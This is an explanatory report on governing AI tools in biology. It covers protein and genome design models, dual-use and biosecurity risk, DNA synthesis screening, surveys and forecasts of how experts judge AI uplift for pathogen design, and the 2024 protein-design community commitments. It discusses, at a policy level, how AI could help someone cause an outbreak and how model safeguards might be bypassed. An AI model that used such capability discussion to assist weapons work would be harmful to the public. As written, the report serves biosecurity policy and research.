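# Responsible use of AI in biological research: building norms and joint work among AI, biology and biosecurity experts

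## The tools, the risks and the three groups of experts

Responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) in biological research means building and using AI tools in ways that keep their benefits while limiting the chance of an accident or a deliberate attack. Biologists already use AI to predict the shapes of proteins, design new ones, interpret genomes and, increasingly, plan and run experiments. Some of the same abilities could help someone deliberately start an outbreak. Governments have so far written few binding rules for the specialised models. Responsible use therefore depends heavily on what developers, laboratories, funders and journals treat as normal conduct, and on whether specialists in AI, biology and security can agree about what the tools do.

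### What the tools do

A biological AI model is one whose developers trained it mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, structures or laboratory measurements. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training procedure for proteins, in which developers hide a few of the amino acids (the building blocks of the chain), have the model predict them, adjust the model to correct its errors, and repeat this across millions of sequences. This requires no hand-labelled data. The model learns patterns that evolution has left in proteins, and researchers can then use it for tasks it was not trained to do. For instance, if the model gives a mutated sequence a much lower probability than the original, the mutation is more likely to damage the protein.

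The best-known use is predicting protein structure. A protein is a chain that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In a blind contest in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes far more accurately than any earlier system. AlphaFold 3 later predicted how proteins fit together with DNA, small molecules and other partners, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts. The free AlphaFold Database now holds more than 241 million predicted structures, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar enzyme in a soil bacterium can often look up its probable shape in minutes.

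In protein design, the researcher specifies what a protein should do or bind to, and the model proposes one that need not exist in nature. RFdiffusion3, from a laboratory at the University of Washington, starts with randomly scattered atoms and rearranges them in small steps until they fit the request. The Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025) mentions enzymes that break down microplastics as one possible product. Success rates in the laboratory can be high. Researchers at Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, used a 2026 model called ESMFold2 to design small proteins that bind to five targets from cancer and immune research, and reported hit rates of 36% to 88%.

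Genome models learn from DNA. *AlphaGenome Atlas* (Kohli and Avsec, 2026) describes a database of predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. A team at the Broad Institute used the database on unsolved cases of rare disease. In one case, it gave a high rank to a change in the gene DNM1 that probably disrupts how the cell cuts and joins the gene's message, and this evidence helped to solve the case. Some genome models also generate new sequences. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. Researchers have since used it to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria and that might one day treat resistant infections.

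A general-purpose AI model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, works in ordinary language and serves many fields besides biology. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a routine example. Chemists who have made a compound must check its identity and purity by working through instrument files by hand. Claude Opus 5 completed this analysis in under 25 minutes from the raw files and a short request. It calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's own figure of 96.33%.

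An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps, including running other software. In the protein half of the same work, Anthropic gave Claude models a long set of instructions, 15 target proteins and the computing power to run specialised design models that were already public. Staff then approved access requests and kept the machines running, but offered no scientific guidance. Two outside companies made and tested the 1,320 resulting designs. About 27% of them (354) bound, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15%, and these covered 14 of the 15 targets. Agents can also direct robots. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a loop in which GPT-5 proposed a batch of experiments, an automated laboratory ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, the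 cost of making a harmless glowing protein had fallen by 40%. People still had to handle the reagents and improve the protocols.

These categories are starting to overlap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, and gave laboratory evidence of binding for five targets. A rule of conduct that covered only models trained on biological data would not apply to these general-purpose models.

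### Dual use, and the step from file to molecule

Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that researchers used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which changes would let the virus escape immunity, and that this helped vaccine work. The same predictions could interest someone who wanted the virus to escape immunity. It is also hard to tell reliably from a request who is asking or why. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that the company found intent hard to determine because capable users can hide their motives.

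Biosafety means preventing accidents with biological material, such as leaks, spills and infected technicians. Biosecurity means preventing theft and deliberate misuse of biological material, knowledge or tools. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that discussion of AI has focused on misuse and neglected accidents, which are more frequent though usually less severe. If AI lets more people attempt ambitious experiments, some will be hobbyists or thinly funded laboratories with good intentions and little safety training. Better biosafety would help prevent their accidents, whereas looking for people who intend harm would not.

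A design for a protein or a genome is a string of letters in a file, which cannot infect anyone by itself. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, from August 2026, explains that somebody still has to turn the sequence into physical genetic material, assemble it correctly and test it under the right laboratory conditions. According to the Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, researchers built and tested 285 of the bacteriophage designs and 16 worked, even though the researchers were experts and the genome was very small, with 11 genes. Chan and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that AI helps people mainly with digital tasks and much less with physical ones. They know of no published case in which AI designed a new human pathogen that experiments then confirmed, but they think the barriers between designing something and building it are shrinking as laboratories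 automate. A design file also poses a lasting risk, because anyone can copy it for free and keep it until they find the means to build what it describes.

Most ways of turning a digital design into a molecule involve manufacturing DNA, so that step is a natural checkpoint. In DNA synthesis screening, makers of synthetic DNA check who is ordering and whether the sequence is hazardous. Traditionally, they have looked for resemblance to known dangerous sequences. Gavi warns that this method may not work well on really new sequences, which is why researchers now also consider what a sequence might do.

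### Three groups of experts

One person rarely has all the knowledge needed to judge any of this. The grouping below is rough, since the Institute for Protein Design, for example, both builds models and tests proteins, but it matches how most people in the field trained and who pays them.

AI developers know what data went into a model, how it learned, and how its scores change with more computing power. They know less about laboratory work, and even less about which abilities would matter to an attacker. Chan and colleagues criticize developers and policymakers for not setting clear, consistent boundaries around the model capabilities that create the greatest risks. Developers' habits also come from fields where a computer can check the answer. Joy Jiao, who leads life-sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that a task such as designing the optimal experiment has no right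 answer, so a solution is hard both to produce and to verify. Developers are also rewarded when others use their models, because companies need customers and academic developers need people to adopt their work. The Arc Institute's account of Evo 2's first year lists more than 200 citations, 88,000 downloads from one site and 100,000 from another. It also describes the model's safety testing, but safety has no comparable public measures.

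Laboratory biologists know which steps usually fail when a plan is tried on real cells, and how much of a method is left out of the written protocol. That knowledge is the best check on an alarming benchmark score, and sometimes on a comforting one. But they often cannot tell when to trust a model. Nobody reads protein sequences fluently enough to spot errors the way any fluent reader can spot a chatbot's broken sentence. Cai and colleagues point out that a good test result may therefore reflect a real biological principle or merely a shortcut that happens to work on that test. Biologists also work among well-meaning colleagues, so a stranger's misuse of their published work can seem remote. Their careers depend on papers, grants and being first, and thinking about how a project might go wrong helps very little with any of these.

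Biosecurity specialists come from public health, defence, arms control and policy. They know how past weapons programmes worked and why many of them fell short. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025) notes that the state programmes of the Second World War often had trouble with production and delivery, well after the scientific work. These specialists also know how much the equipment and materials for a weapon overlap with those of ordinary medicine. They tend to know less about the current state of the tools, which changes faster than policy work does, and their means of catching up are imperfect. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), who has spent some 15 years in and around biodefence, examines how far existing tests of AI models are from estimating real-world risk. The specialists' incentives probably favour warning. No one gets credit for an attack that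 never came, a missed threat can end a career, and a needless restriction burdens someone else's laboratory. Some of the evidence is also secret, so outsiders cannot check it.

The three groups have very different evidence and rewards, so they are unlikely to agree. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* finds that opinions on how credible the threat is vary widely by discipline.

### What a norm is, and why so much depends on norms here

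A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, upheld by colleagues, employers, funders and journals rather than by law. For example, to keep hazardous DNA from people who might misuse it, a legislature could require every supplier to screen its orders and fine those that do not. An engineer could build a technical safeguard, such as a synthesis machine that will not start until its software has checked the sequence. A norm exists when laboratories buy only from suppliers that screen their orders, because the laboratories' funders ask about it and their peers would think badly of them otherwise.

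Norms do not restrain a person who means harm and does not care what peers think, but they do influence the honest majority who decide, at an earlier stage, which models to build, what data to put into them and who may download them.

Those decisions matter more in biology because technical safeguards are less effective there. A company can train a chatbot to decline a dangerous request, but a model that takes in one DNA sequence and puts out another has no representation of what the user intends, as Chan and colleagues explain, so it cannot refuse. Its developers can leave hazardous data out of the training, as Evo 2's did with viruses that infect people, animals and plants. They can also keep the model on their own servers and monitor its use. Many instead release open weights, the model's trained parameters, so that anyone can run or alter it. After that, they can no longer monitor its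 use or take it back.

There are good reasons to share biological tools openly. David Baker, who directs the Institute for Protein Design, argues that discovery multiplies when researchers from São Paulo to Nairobi can download the same code. But openness appears to follow custom more than any judgement of risk. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological tools in which 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Among the tools that the analysts classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open, and there was no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it. Developers of general-purpose models restrict access more. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind* says that OpenAI offers its life-sciences model only to eligible organisations. In August 2026 Anthropic was withholding protein design from general users of Claude Fable 5, though the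 specialised models that Claude had operated in its protein experiment were public throughout.

The law does little to fill this gap. Bettelheim and Owens report that in the United States, AI companies and federal officials consult one another about risks voluntarily. They also report that researchers at six universities have warned that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments, a practice that other parts of the life sciences would not tolerate.

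The precedent scientists cite is a meeting about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume them. They agreed to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and to postpone the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the work it funded. The organisers left deliberate misuse off the agenda, and few people could do the experiments at the time. Developers of AI-enabled biological tools are far more scattered today. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 such tools across 76 countries. Protein designers nonetheless wrote their own voluntary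 commitments in 2024, and a meeting at Asilomar in 2025 produced a new statement.

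## Finding out where the three groups see the risk differently

An institution that wants its researchers to behave differently should first find out what they already think. Some biologists may ignore deliberate misuse because nobody has raised it with them, and a short course might change that. Others may have thought about it and decided that the danger is exaggerated, in which case the course would mostly annoy them. The published evidence on these views comes from a few surveys, interview studies and forecasting exercises, most of them small. No one appears to have asked AI developers, biologists and biosecurity specialists the same questions in a single study.

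### Biologists and their own standards

Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, compared biologists' habits with a standard the biologists set themselves. In January and February 2022, they emailed 347 people in the life-science departments of one prestigious US university, and 183 replied. They excluded 56 responses from people who rushed or failed an attention check. The remaining 127 were faculty, postdoctoral researchers, students and staff who work directly with DNA or RNA, almost all in low- or moderate-containment laboratories.

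To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers gave each person one of four versions at random. Three versions asked the same questions about different risks: laboratory accidents (35 people), deliberate misuse of the laboratory's biological material (37), and the release of information that others could misuse (33). The fourth asked 22 people about who or what such research could harm. The main comparison was between how often people said they considered the risk in their own laboratory's work and how often they thought a typical scientist in their research community should consider it. People met their own standard if they considered the risk at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should.

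| Risk | Faculty who met their own standard | Other researchers who met their own standard | All respondents with formal training on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 | 70% |
| Deliberate misuse | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 | 13% |
| Release of information | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 | 7% |

The survey does not establish that researchers fall further short of their own standard on misuse than on accidents. By the usual 95% calculation, the misuse result of 1 in 24 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.1% to about 21%, and the accident result of 4 in 19 with about 6% to 46%. These ranges overlap, and the faculty numbers are smaller still. The survey does support the cruder conclusion that few non-faculty researchers met their own standard (9 of 65 across all three risks), and the most common answer about misuse and information release was that they had never considered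 them. The gap in training is also too wide to attribute to chance, even though each percentage is based on at most 37 people.

The shortfall can be read more charitably. Of the 91 people who estimated how much harm their laboratory could do if it were careless, 71 said little or none. Someone in such a laboratory could consistently believe that scientists in general should think about misuse every month but that they personally need not. Greene and colleagues are wary of these reassuring estimates because the people who made them had mostly had no training on the subject and rarely discussed it. Finding out which view is right would require looking at the actual projects, not just questionnaire answers, and specialists disagree widely about how much of synthetic biology has dual-use potential.

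Among respondents, 82% of those with the misuse version and 93% of those with the information version agreed that considering the risk was unofficially their job. But they lacked a reason to act on it, and only seven people thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of these risks. They also expected information risks to become more of a burden as a project went on, with the average rating rising from 2.39 on a five-point scale during design to 3.29 during writing and publication. The problem looks much more like a shortage of time, training and reward than a disagreement about values.

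The survey covers one university, and the people who ignored the email were probably less interested in safety than those who answered. It also predates ChatGPT and includes no questions about AI tools. It works best as a baseline for how biologists think about security in general.

### What virologists and protein designers doubt

Walsh and Gronvall (2025) report opinions about AI itself in *Virologist Opinions*. They interviewed 21 people for about 45 minutes each between May and July 2024 and analysed 20 of the interviews, 19 of them with academic virologists. They had approached 84 people, most of whom had written about virology policy, and 54 never replied. The sample therefore probably leans towards virologists who follow policy, but very few of the people interviewed knew much about the current debate on AI and the life sciences.

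Several doubted that AI could help anyone design a worse pathogen. They argued that nature is already very good at making pathogens worse and scientists cannot do it routinely, so it was unclear why software trained on scientists' data would manage it. They also struggled to see why an attacker would use AI at all. Some of this scepticism came from experience with tools that had given them wrong or incomplete answers. The risks they raised were often more ordinary, such as falsified data and a generation of students who can no longer troubleshoot an experiment.

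The interviewers had planned to discuss red-teaming (authorised attempts to find a system's weaknesses so they can be fixed) and other ways of evaluating AI models. Most interviewees did not know these methods. After the first few conversations, the interviewers narrowed the topic to what evidence would show that a model could design a novel pathogen. Many interviewees objected that "novel" was undefined, since it could mean a slight variant of a known virus or something with an entirely new function. Most wanted laboratory data, and nobody suggested that computer results alone would be enough.

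That demand is reasonable but hard to meet. As the interviewees pointed out, making a suspected new pathogen just to test software would be dangerous and would bring little or no benefit. Evaluators therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as written tests or experiments on harmless organisms, and virologists can dismiss all of it as irrelevant. The solution is to ask virologists beforehand which indirect result would change their minds.

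The virologists overwhelmingly wanted experts in virology and AI to take part in making policy. They typically preferred that these experts help draft it rather than comment on a finished text. Some virologists had already complained that a US advisory board drew up its 2023 recommendations on risky pathogen research without enough virology expertise. Nearly all the interviewees also opposed a fixed list of experiments that nobody should run on a computer, in some cases because they thought the real danger came from laboratory work, which safety and security rules already cover.

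Walsh and Gronvall interviewed academics in the United States and did not design the study to count how many held each view. Many interviewees expected to change their minds as the tools improved. AI-designed bacteriophages have since worked in the laboratory. This is weak evidence about viruses that infect people, but the same virologists might answer differently today because of it.

Protein designers know the AI tools far better, because many of them build the tools. Rosetta Commons is a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develop and use software for predicting and designing proteins. *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of this community that some of its members ran in November 2024. Attendees at a conference in Denmark filled in a two-minute questionnaire, which the organisers then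 shared on the consortium's online workspace. About three-quarters of the responses came during the conference, and between 48 and 54 people answered each question.

A majority of respondents were at least moderately familiar with biosecurity and felt confident that they could evaluate the biosecurity risks of their own work. Roughly half had seen at least one published article that concerned them because of its safety or security implications. Opinions ranged widely on whether it is sometimes justified to limit access to protein-design tools for safety or security reasons, but most respondents did not find the justifications developers had given for doing so credible. Some suspected that companies were using safety as cover for commercial interests, and the disputes over Google DeepMind's release of AlphaMissense and AlphaFold 3 had added to that suspicion.

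This result matters for writing shared rules. A protein designer may accept that some models are dangerous and still reject a restriction because of who is proposing it. More evidence about the model will not resolve that objection. It might help to publish the reasons for a decision, or to have someone without a commercial stake make it.

The sample was small, mostly European and self-selected. The organisers also told people that their answers might support a submission to the US government, which gave anyone who feared regulation a reason to take part. Curtis and colleagues reasonably treat respondents' confidence in judging their own work as a sign that researchers could contribute to policy, but being confident doesn't mean they judge it well, and nobody checked their judgements against anyone else's.

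Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) reports that many scientists think biological AI helps defenders more than attackers. Some experts favour strict limits on access, while others fear that badly designed safeguards would hold back researchers at poorer institutions, who depend on open software.

### AI developers, the least studied group

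No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked AI developers specifically about biological risk. Walsh and Gronvall named developers among the groups whose views still needed study. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, drew on interviews with more than 20 experts, including developers of biological design tools. It was meant to collect possible safeguards, so it does not show how many developers favour each one.

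The nearest substitute is a general survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. About 7.6% started the questionnaire, and the researchers analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at only 10.6%. Existential risk, meaning a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, drew 3.4%. The researchers sorted the answers into about 50 categories, none of which was about biology or weapons.

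The question allowed only one worry, so the answers don't show that AI researchers think biological misuse is unlikely. Someone whose main fear was biased hiring software might still consider an engineered epidemic a serious danger. Most respondents were also not the people who decide what to release, since 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The more useful findings here are that two-thirds agreed that creators of AI systems should be responsible for their systems' effects in the world, and that most wanted advanced models to be open source. Those two views are hard to reconcile, because developers lose control of a model once its weights are open.

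More recent surveys of AI experts mix biology with other threats. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for the period to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 26.8% picked it, and they may have been thinking of hackers rather than biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, AI experts and skilled forecasters considered what might cause an AI-driven disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and ranked deliberate weaponisation by people lower.

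Companies' behaviour is another clue to how they see the risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released new general-purpose models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A company may be unwilling to rule out a risk even if its staff think it unlikely, so these decisions do not show how likely staff thought it was. Legal advice and concern about reputation presumably also influenced the decisions.

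*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI specialists, found that those least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This doesn't establish that learning the ideas makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read about safety, and the same pattern would appear even if reading changed nobody's mind. Researchers could test whether it does by giving people information and then asking them again.

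### Forecasts that could be checked

Forecasting studies come closest to showing where the three groups disagree, because they record opinions as numerical predictions that can be checked against events. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* collected predictions from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). Of the experts, 59% said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only.

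The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The researchers then asked how that estimate would change if general-purpose AI models gained particular abilities. If a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, the median rose to 1.5%. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA synthesis screening.

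Most participants thought no model would match the virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute then checked this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than most participants expected. Models had probably also achieved a second capability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

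This probably doesn't mean that experts now put the risk at 1.5%. People who expected the milestone in the 2030s may have imagined it arriving alongside many other advances, and when it came early, they could reasonably decide that it meant less than they had assumed. A later survey by the same institute, which began after o3 had passed the test, gives some support for this. Its participants put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at a median of 0.3%, although they were different people and the survey defined such an outbreak slightly more broadly.

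In that later survey, experts also made the opposite mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of a laboratory trial with novices before anyone had seen the results, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The trial measured uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with other resources alone. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to complete three core laboratory tasks with only the internet, and 27% with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

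Experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help at the laboratory bench. Both errors would follow from assuming that AI's ability to answer questions about laboratory work improves together with its ability to help a beginner do that work.

The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, with medians of 30% of novices succeeding without AI and 40% with it. That seems odd given the doubts that virologists had expressed in interviews the year before, but most of their error came from overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians, 8% and 16%, implied that it would double. The virologists may have forgotten how hard their own skills are to learn, as experts often do, while remaining comparatively sceptical about AI. This explanation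 is tentative because there were only 17 virologists.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved noticeably closer together. Parry and colleagues credit both the results and the forecasts. These influences are different, since people who see others' forecasts can move towards the average simply to avoid standing out. An institution that repeats the exercise should show people the evidence first, record their new estimates, and only then reveal everyone else's.

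All the estimates of overall risk deserve caution, because a single year's outcome can't show whether a forecast of 0.3% was accurate. Agreement between small panels is also weaker support than it looks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that certain AI advances could raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and reached similar medians, but they were responding to the report's estimate.

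Biosecurity specialists differ among themselves too. *Anonymous answers*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, collects a dozen replies given not long after ChatGPT appeared. One specialist called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" as a threat but worried that protein-design tools would get around DNA synthesis screening. Another expected chatbots to remove barriers to knowledge very soon. A third had heard too many new technologies described as game-changers over 20 years. They agreed more on priorities than on predictions. Several, including people who disagreed about chatbots, wanted better checks on synthetic DNA.

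### A procedure for an institution

A university, company or funder could run a version of this in a few weeks, before writing any rules. The steps below draw on what worked in these studies and where they fell short.

1. **Choose whom to ask.** Include students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians, since faculty answered differently in the US survey. Invite a random selection and chase the people who do not reply, because volunteers tend to be those who already care. Add the developers of any models that the institution builds or relies on, and specialists from its biosafety and biosecurity offices. Someone outside the respondents' chain of command should collect the answers anonymously. In a small department, report counts instead of percentages, and merge any group so small that colleagues could identify its members.

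2. **Ask about conduct before opinions.** Find out when people last considered misuse, how often they think a colleague should, what training they have had and whom they would call with a concern. Greene and colleagues suggest tying such questions to events in a project, such as a new grant proposal or a new member of the laboratory, because "once a month" may suit no one's work.

3. **Ask for predictions that someone can check.** "Is AI dangerous?" will produce an argument about words. A better question names a task, a kind of user and a date, and defines terms such as "novel". Each person should also say what result would change their mind. The trends in NTI's *Risky Business*, such as AI agents that use biological tools and laboratories that run with little human help, are a reasonable source of topics.

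4. **Hold the facts constant.** Suppose a committee is deciding whether to release a protein model's weights. One member wants to restrict it and puts the chance of serious misuse at 1 in 100. Another wants open release and puts it at 1 in 10,000. Ask both what they would do if the chance were 1 in 1,000. If they now choose the same option, they were disagreeing about facts, and a test or an outside estimate may help. If they still differ, ask how much delay to useful research each would accept to avoid the harm. That is a disagreement about values, and whoever has the authority to decide should do so openly and give reasons.

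5. **Check for distrust.** Ask whether people believe the reasons given for existing restrictions, and whose judgement they would accept. A member who thinks that a restriction serves a company's profits will not change position at step 4 whatever number the committee supplies.

6. **Share the results and ask again.** Biologists who privately think that they should consider misuse more often may not realise that their colleagues think so too. Repeat the factual questions at least once a year, because expert forecasts in this field have gone out of date within months.

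## Writing commitments that a research community will sign

Once a field knows where its members disagree, some of them can try to write down what nearly all of them will accept. The result is usually a code of conduct, a list of norms that the members of a profession or institution promise to follow. Protein designers wrote a prominent one for biological AI models, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024). People with very different views can all sign a code if its wording is vague, but then nobody can check whether they kept their promises.

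### From a meeting in Seattle to 186 signatures

The Institute for Protein Design held a summit in Seattle on 25 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Protein researchers met funders, White House science officials and specialists in cybersecurity, DNA synthesis and emergency response, according to the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*. Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications and one of the drafters, told GeekWire (2024) that the drafters had explicitly modelled their work on the 1975 Asilomar conference. The institute left the summit with a plan for voluntary guidelines, which a task force finished in under five months. Its members included Samuel Curtis, a policy researcher whom Rosetta Commons (2024) later hired to discuss the text with its laboratories.

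*Protein design meets biosecurity* (Baker and Church, 2024) reports that the Seattle meeting recommended screening and logging all synthesised genetic sequences. The final text commits signatories to screening but not logging, probably because most of them buy DNA rather than make it and so cannot promise to keep a manufacturer's records. The institute still campaigns for universal logging, as its page *Responsible AI in Protein Science* explains.

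The drafters launched the statement on 8 March 2024 at a Rosetta Commons conference in Boston. Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024) reported more than 90 names that day. By 21 March there were 158 signatories and 41 supporters, according to MR Online. Only 28 more signatories had joined by 24 April 2025, bringing the total to 186, and no later count appears to have been published. The organisers had probably reached most of the willing people they knew by the end of March 2024.

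Only active developers of AI tools for predicting or designing biological molecules could sign the commitments, though anyone could join a separate list of supporters. The institute addresses its invitation to senior researchers, so the list of signatories mostly leaves out the students and postdoctoral researchers who often write the code and upload the models.

Signatures are also personal, and UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024) states that they do not imply endorsement by the signatory's institution. This matters most in companies, where an employee who signs may not decide on releases. Generate:Biomedicines' *Responsible Use of AI* (2026), a drug company's policy, mentions that several senior staff signed as individuals. The company gets some credit from their signatures, but it has not promised anything under the statement.

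Nobody from Google DeepMind was among the early signatories, but two of its researchers were on the list by April 2025. Nobody on it gave OpenAI or Anthropic as an affiliation, although both companies' models now do protein-design work. Six signatories worked at institutions in China, and none in India or Africa. These gaps may matter less for the largest models. *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) examined 59 publications on biological models and found that 83% had an author in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany. But the broader count mentioned earlier included AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, and a signature drive run through one field's conferences will miss many of the tools' developers.

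### What the signatories promised, and who could tell

The ten commitments fall into five groups.

| Subject | What signatories promise | Could an outsider tell whether they kept the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of research | To work for society's benefit, avoid research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse, and support the response to outbreaks | Rarely |
| Synthetic DNA | To buy only from suppliers that demonstrate industry-standard screening, and to support better screening | Yes for purchases, with access to the orders |
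| Evaluation | To evaluate their software continuously, reduce meaningful risks, improve evaluation methods and review the field at regular, secure meetings | Only if developers publish what they did |
| Reporting and disclosure | To report concerning research practices, and to communicate the benefits and risks of their own work | No for reports, yes for disclosures |
| Revision | To revise the text as needed and share it with newcomers | Partly |

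The promises about what to research are the hardest to check. A project that a researcher decides not to start leaves no public trace, and each signatory decides what counts as "overall harm". A promise to avoid research that is likely to enable misuse could rule out much of the field if signatories read it strictly, because so many of the field's tools are dual-use. Curtis and colleagues point out, for example, that gene therapy requires viruses that researchers have modified to reach particular cells. But signatories could also read the promise loosely enough to continue with everything they had planned. Work on outbreaks is easier to see, but it is weak evidence that signing changed anything, because the Institute for Protein Design had already helped to create a COVID-19 vaccine that regulators in South Korea and the United Kingdom approved before the statement existed.

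The promise about buying DNA is the easiest of the ten to check, because it names an action and every purchase leaves an invoice. A university's purchasing office could compare a year of orders with a list of suppliers that screen. The drafters suggested that signatories create and share such a list, and that journals could make screening a condition of publication. However, the text does not define "industry-standard" or cover laboratories that make DNA on their own machines. Anyone who already buys from a large supplier that screens can also keep the promise without doing anything new, so high compliance would not show that many people had changed their habits.

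Another suggested way to keep this promise was to support policies that require screening. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists David Baker, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among those who have since signed an open letter urging the US government to make screening of DNA orders compulsory.

Outsiders can judge whether developers keep their promise to evaluate software only if the developers publish their evaluations. In December 2024, nine months after the launch, Curtis and colleagues knew of no common method for evaluating the risks of biological AI models, and of no team that had decided in advance which result would lead it to take precautions. When asked how they had carried out evaluations relevant to biosecurity, some protein designers described checks on individual proteins, such as toxicity tests. None described checking a whole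 model, though many of them may have used models rather than developed them.

The same authors did find four teams that had assessed a model or reduced its risks. EvolutionaryScale, for example, removed viral and toxin data from the training set of its open protein model and measured how the removal affected performance. A team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison calculated what share of the viruses in its training data infect humans, and asked independent experts to consider the model's impact before release. These are good examples of what keeping the promise could involve, but the statement may not have caused the work. The developers of the original Evo genome model, one of the four cases, had filtered their data before the statement came out.

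Outsiders can only partly check the promise to hold regular, secure meetings. They can find out that a meeting took place, but keeping it secure means keeping some of the discussion private. That limit is reasonable if participants need to discuss weaknesses that others could exploit.

The reporting commitment mentions "appropriate authorities" without identifying them, so a postdoctoral researcher worried about a colleague's project would not learn from it whom to call. Compliance is also hard to check. Individual reports have to stay confidential, and even a published total would be ambiguous, since zero reports could mean that nothing was wrong or that nobody dared to report it. Disclosure is much easier to check because a reader can look for a passage on risks in the paper, although a stock sentence copied from the previous paper would technically be enough.

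No date has been set for revising the text, and nobody is responsible for doing so. The copy with names updated to April 2025 still carries the original date of March 2024. Signatories have done more to share the text with newcomers. Rosetta Commons (2025) describes a biosecurity module that Curtis and Jeffrey Gray, a signatory, prepared for protein-design courses at Johns Hopkins University. Students in the courses discussed the community's values and the tension between openness and security.

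### Open by default, with an exception

Access to models was probably the most delicate part to draft, because protein designers disagreed about restrictions. The commitments make openness the default. Before sharing software widely, developers assess how much risk the release would add to existing risks. They limit access only for systems with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks", and disclose those risks to appropriate audiences.

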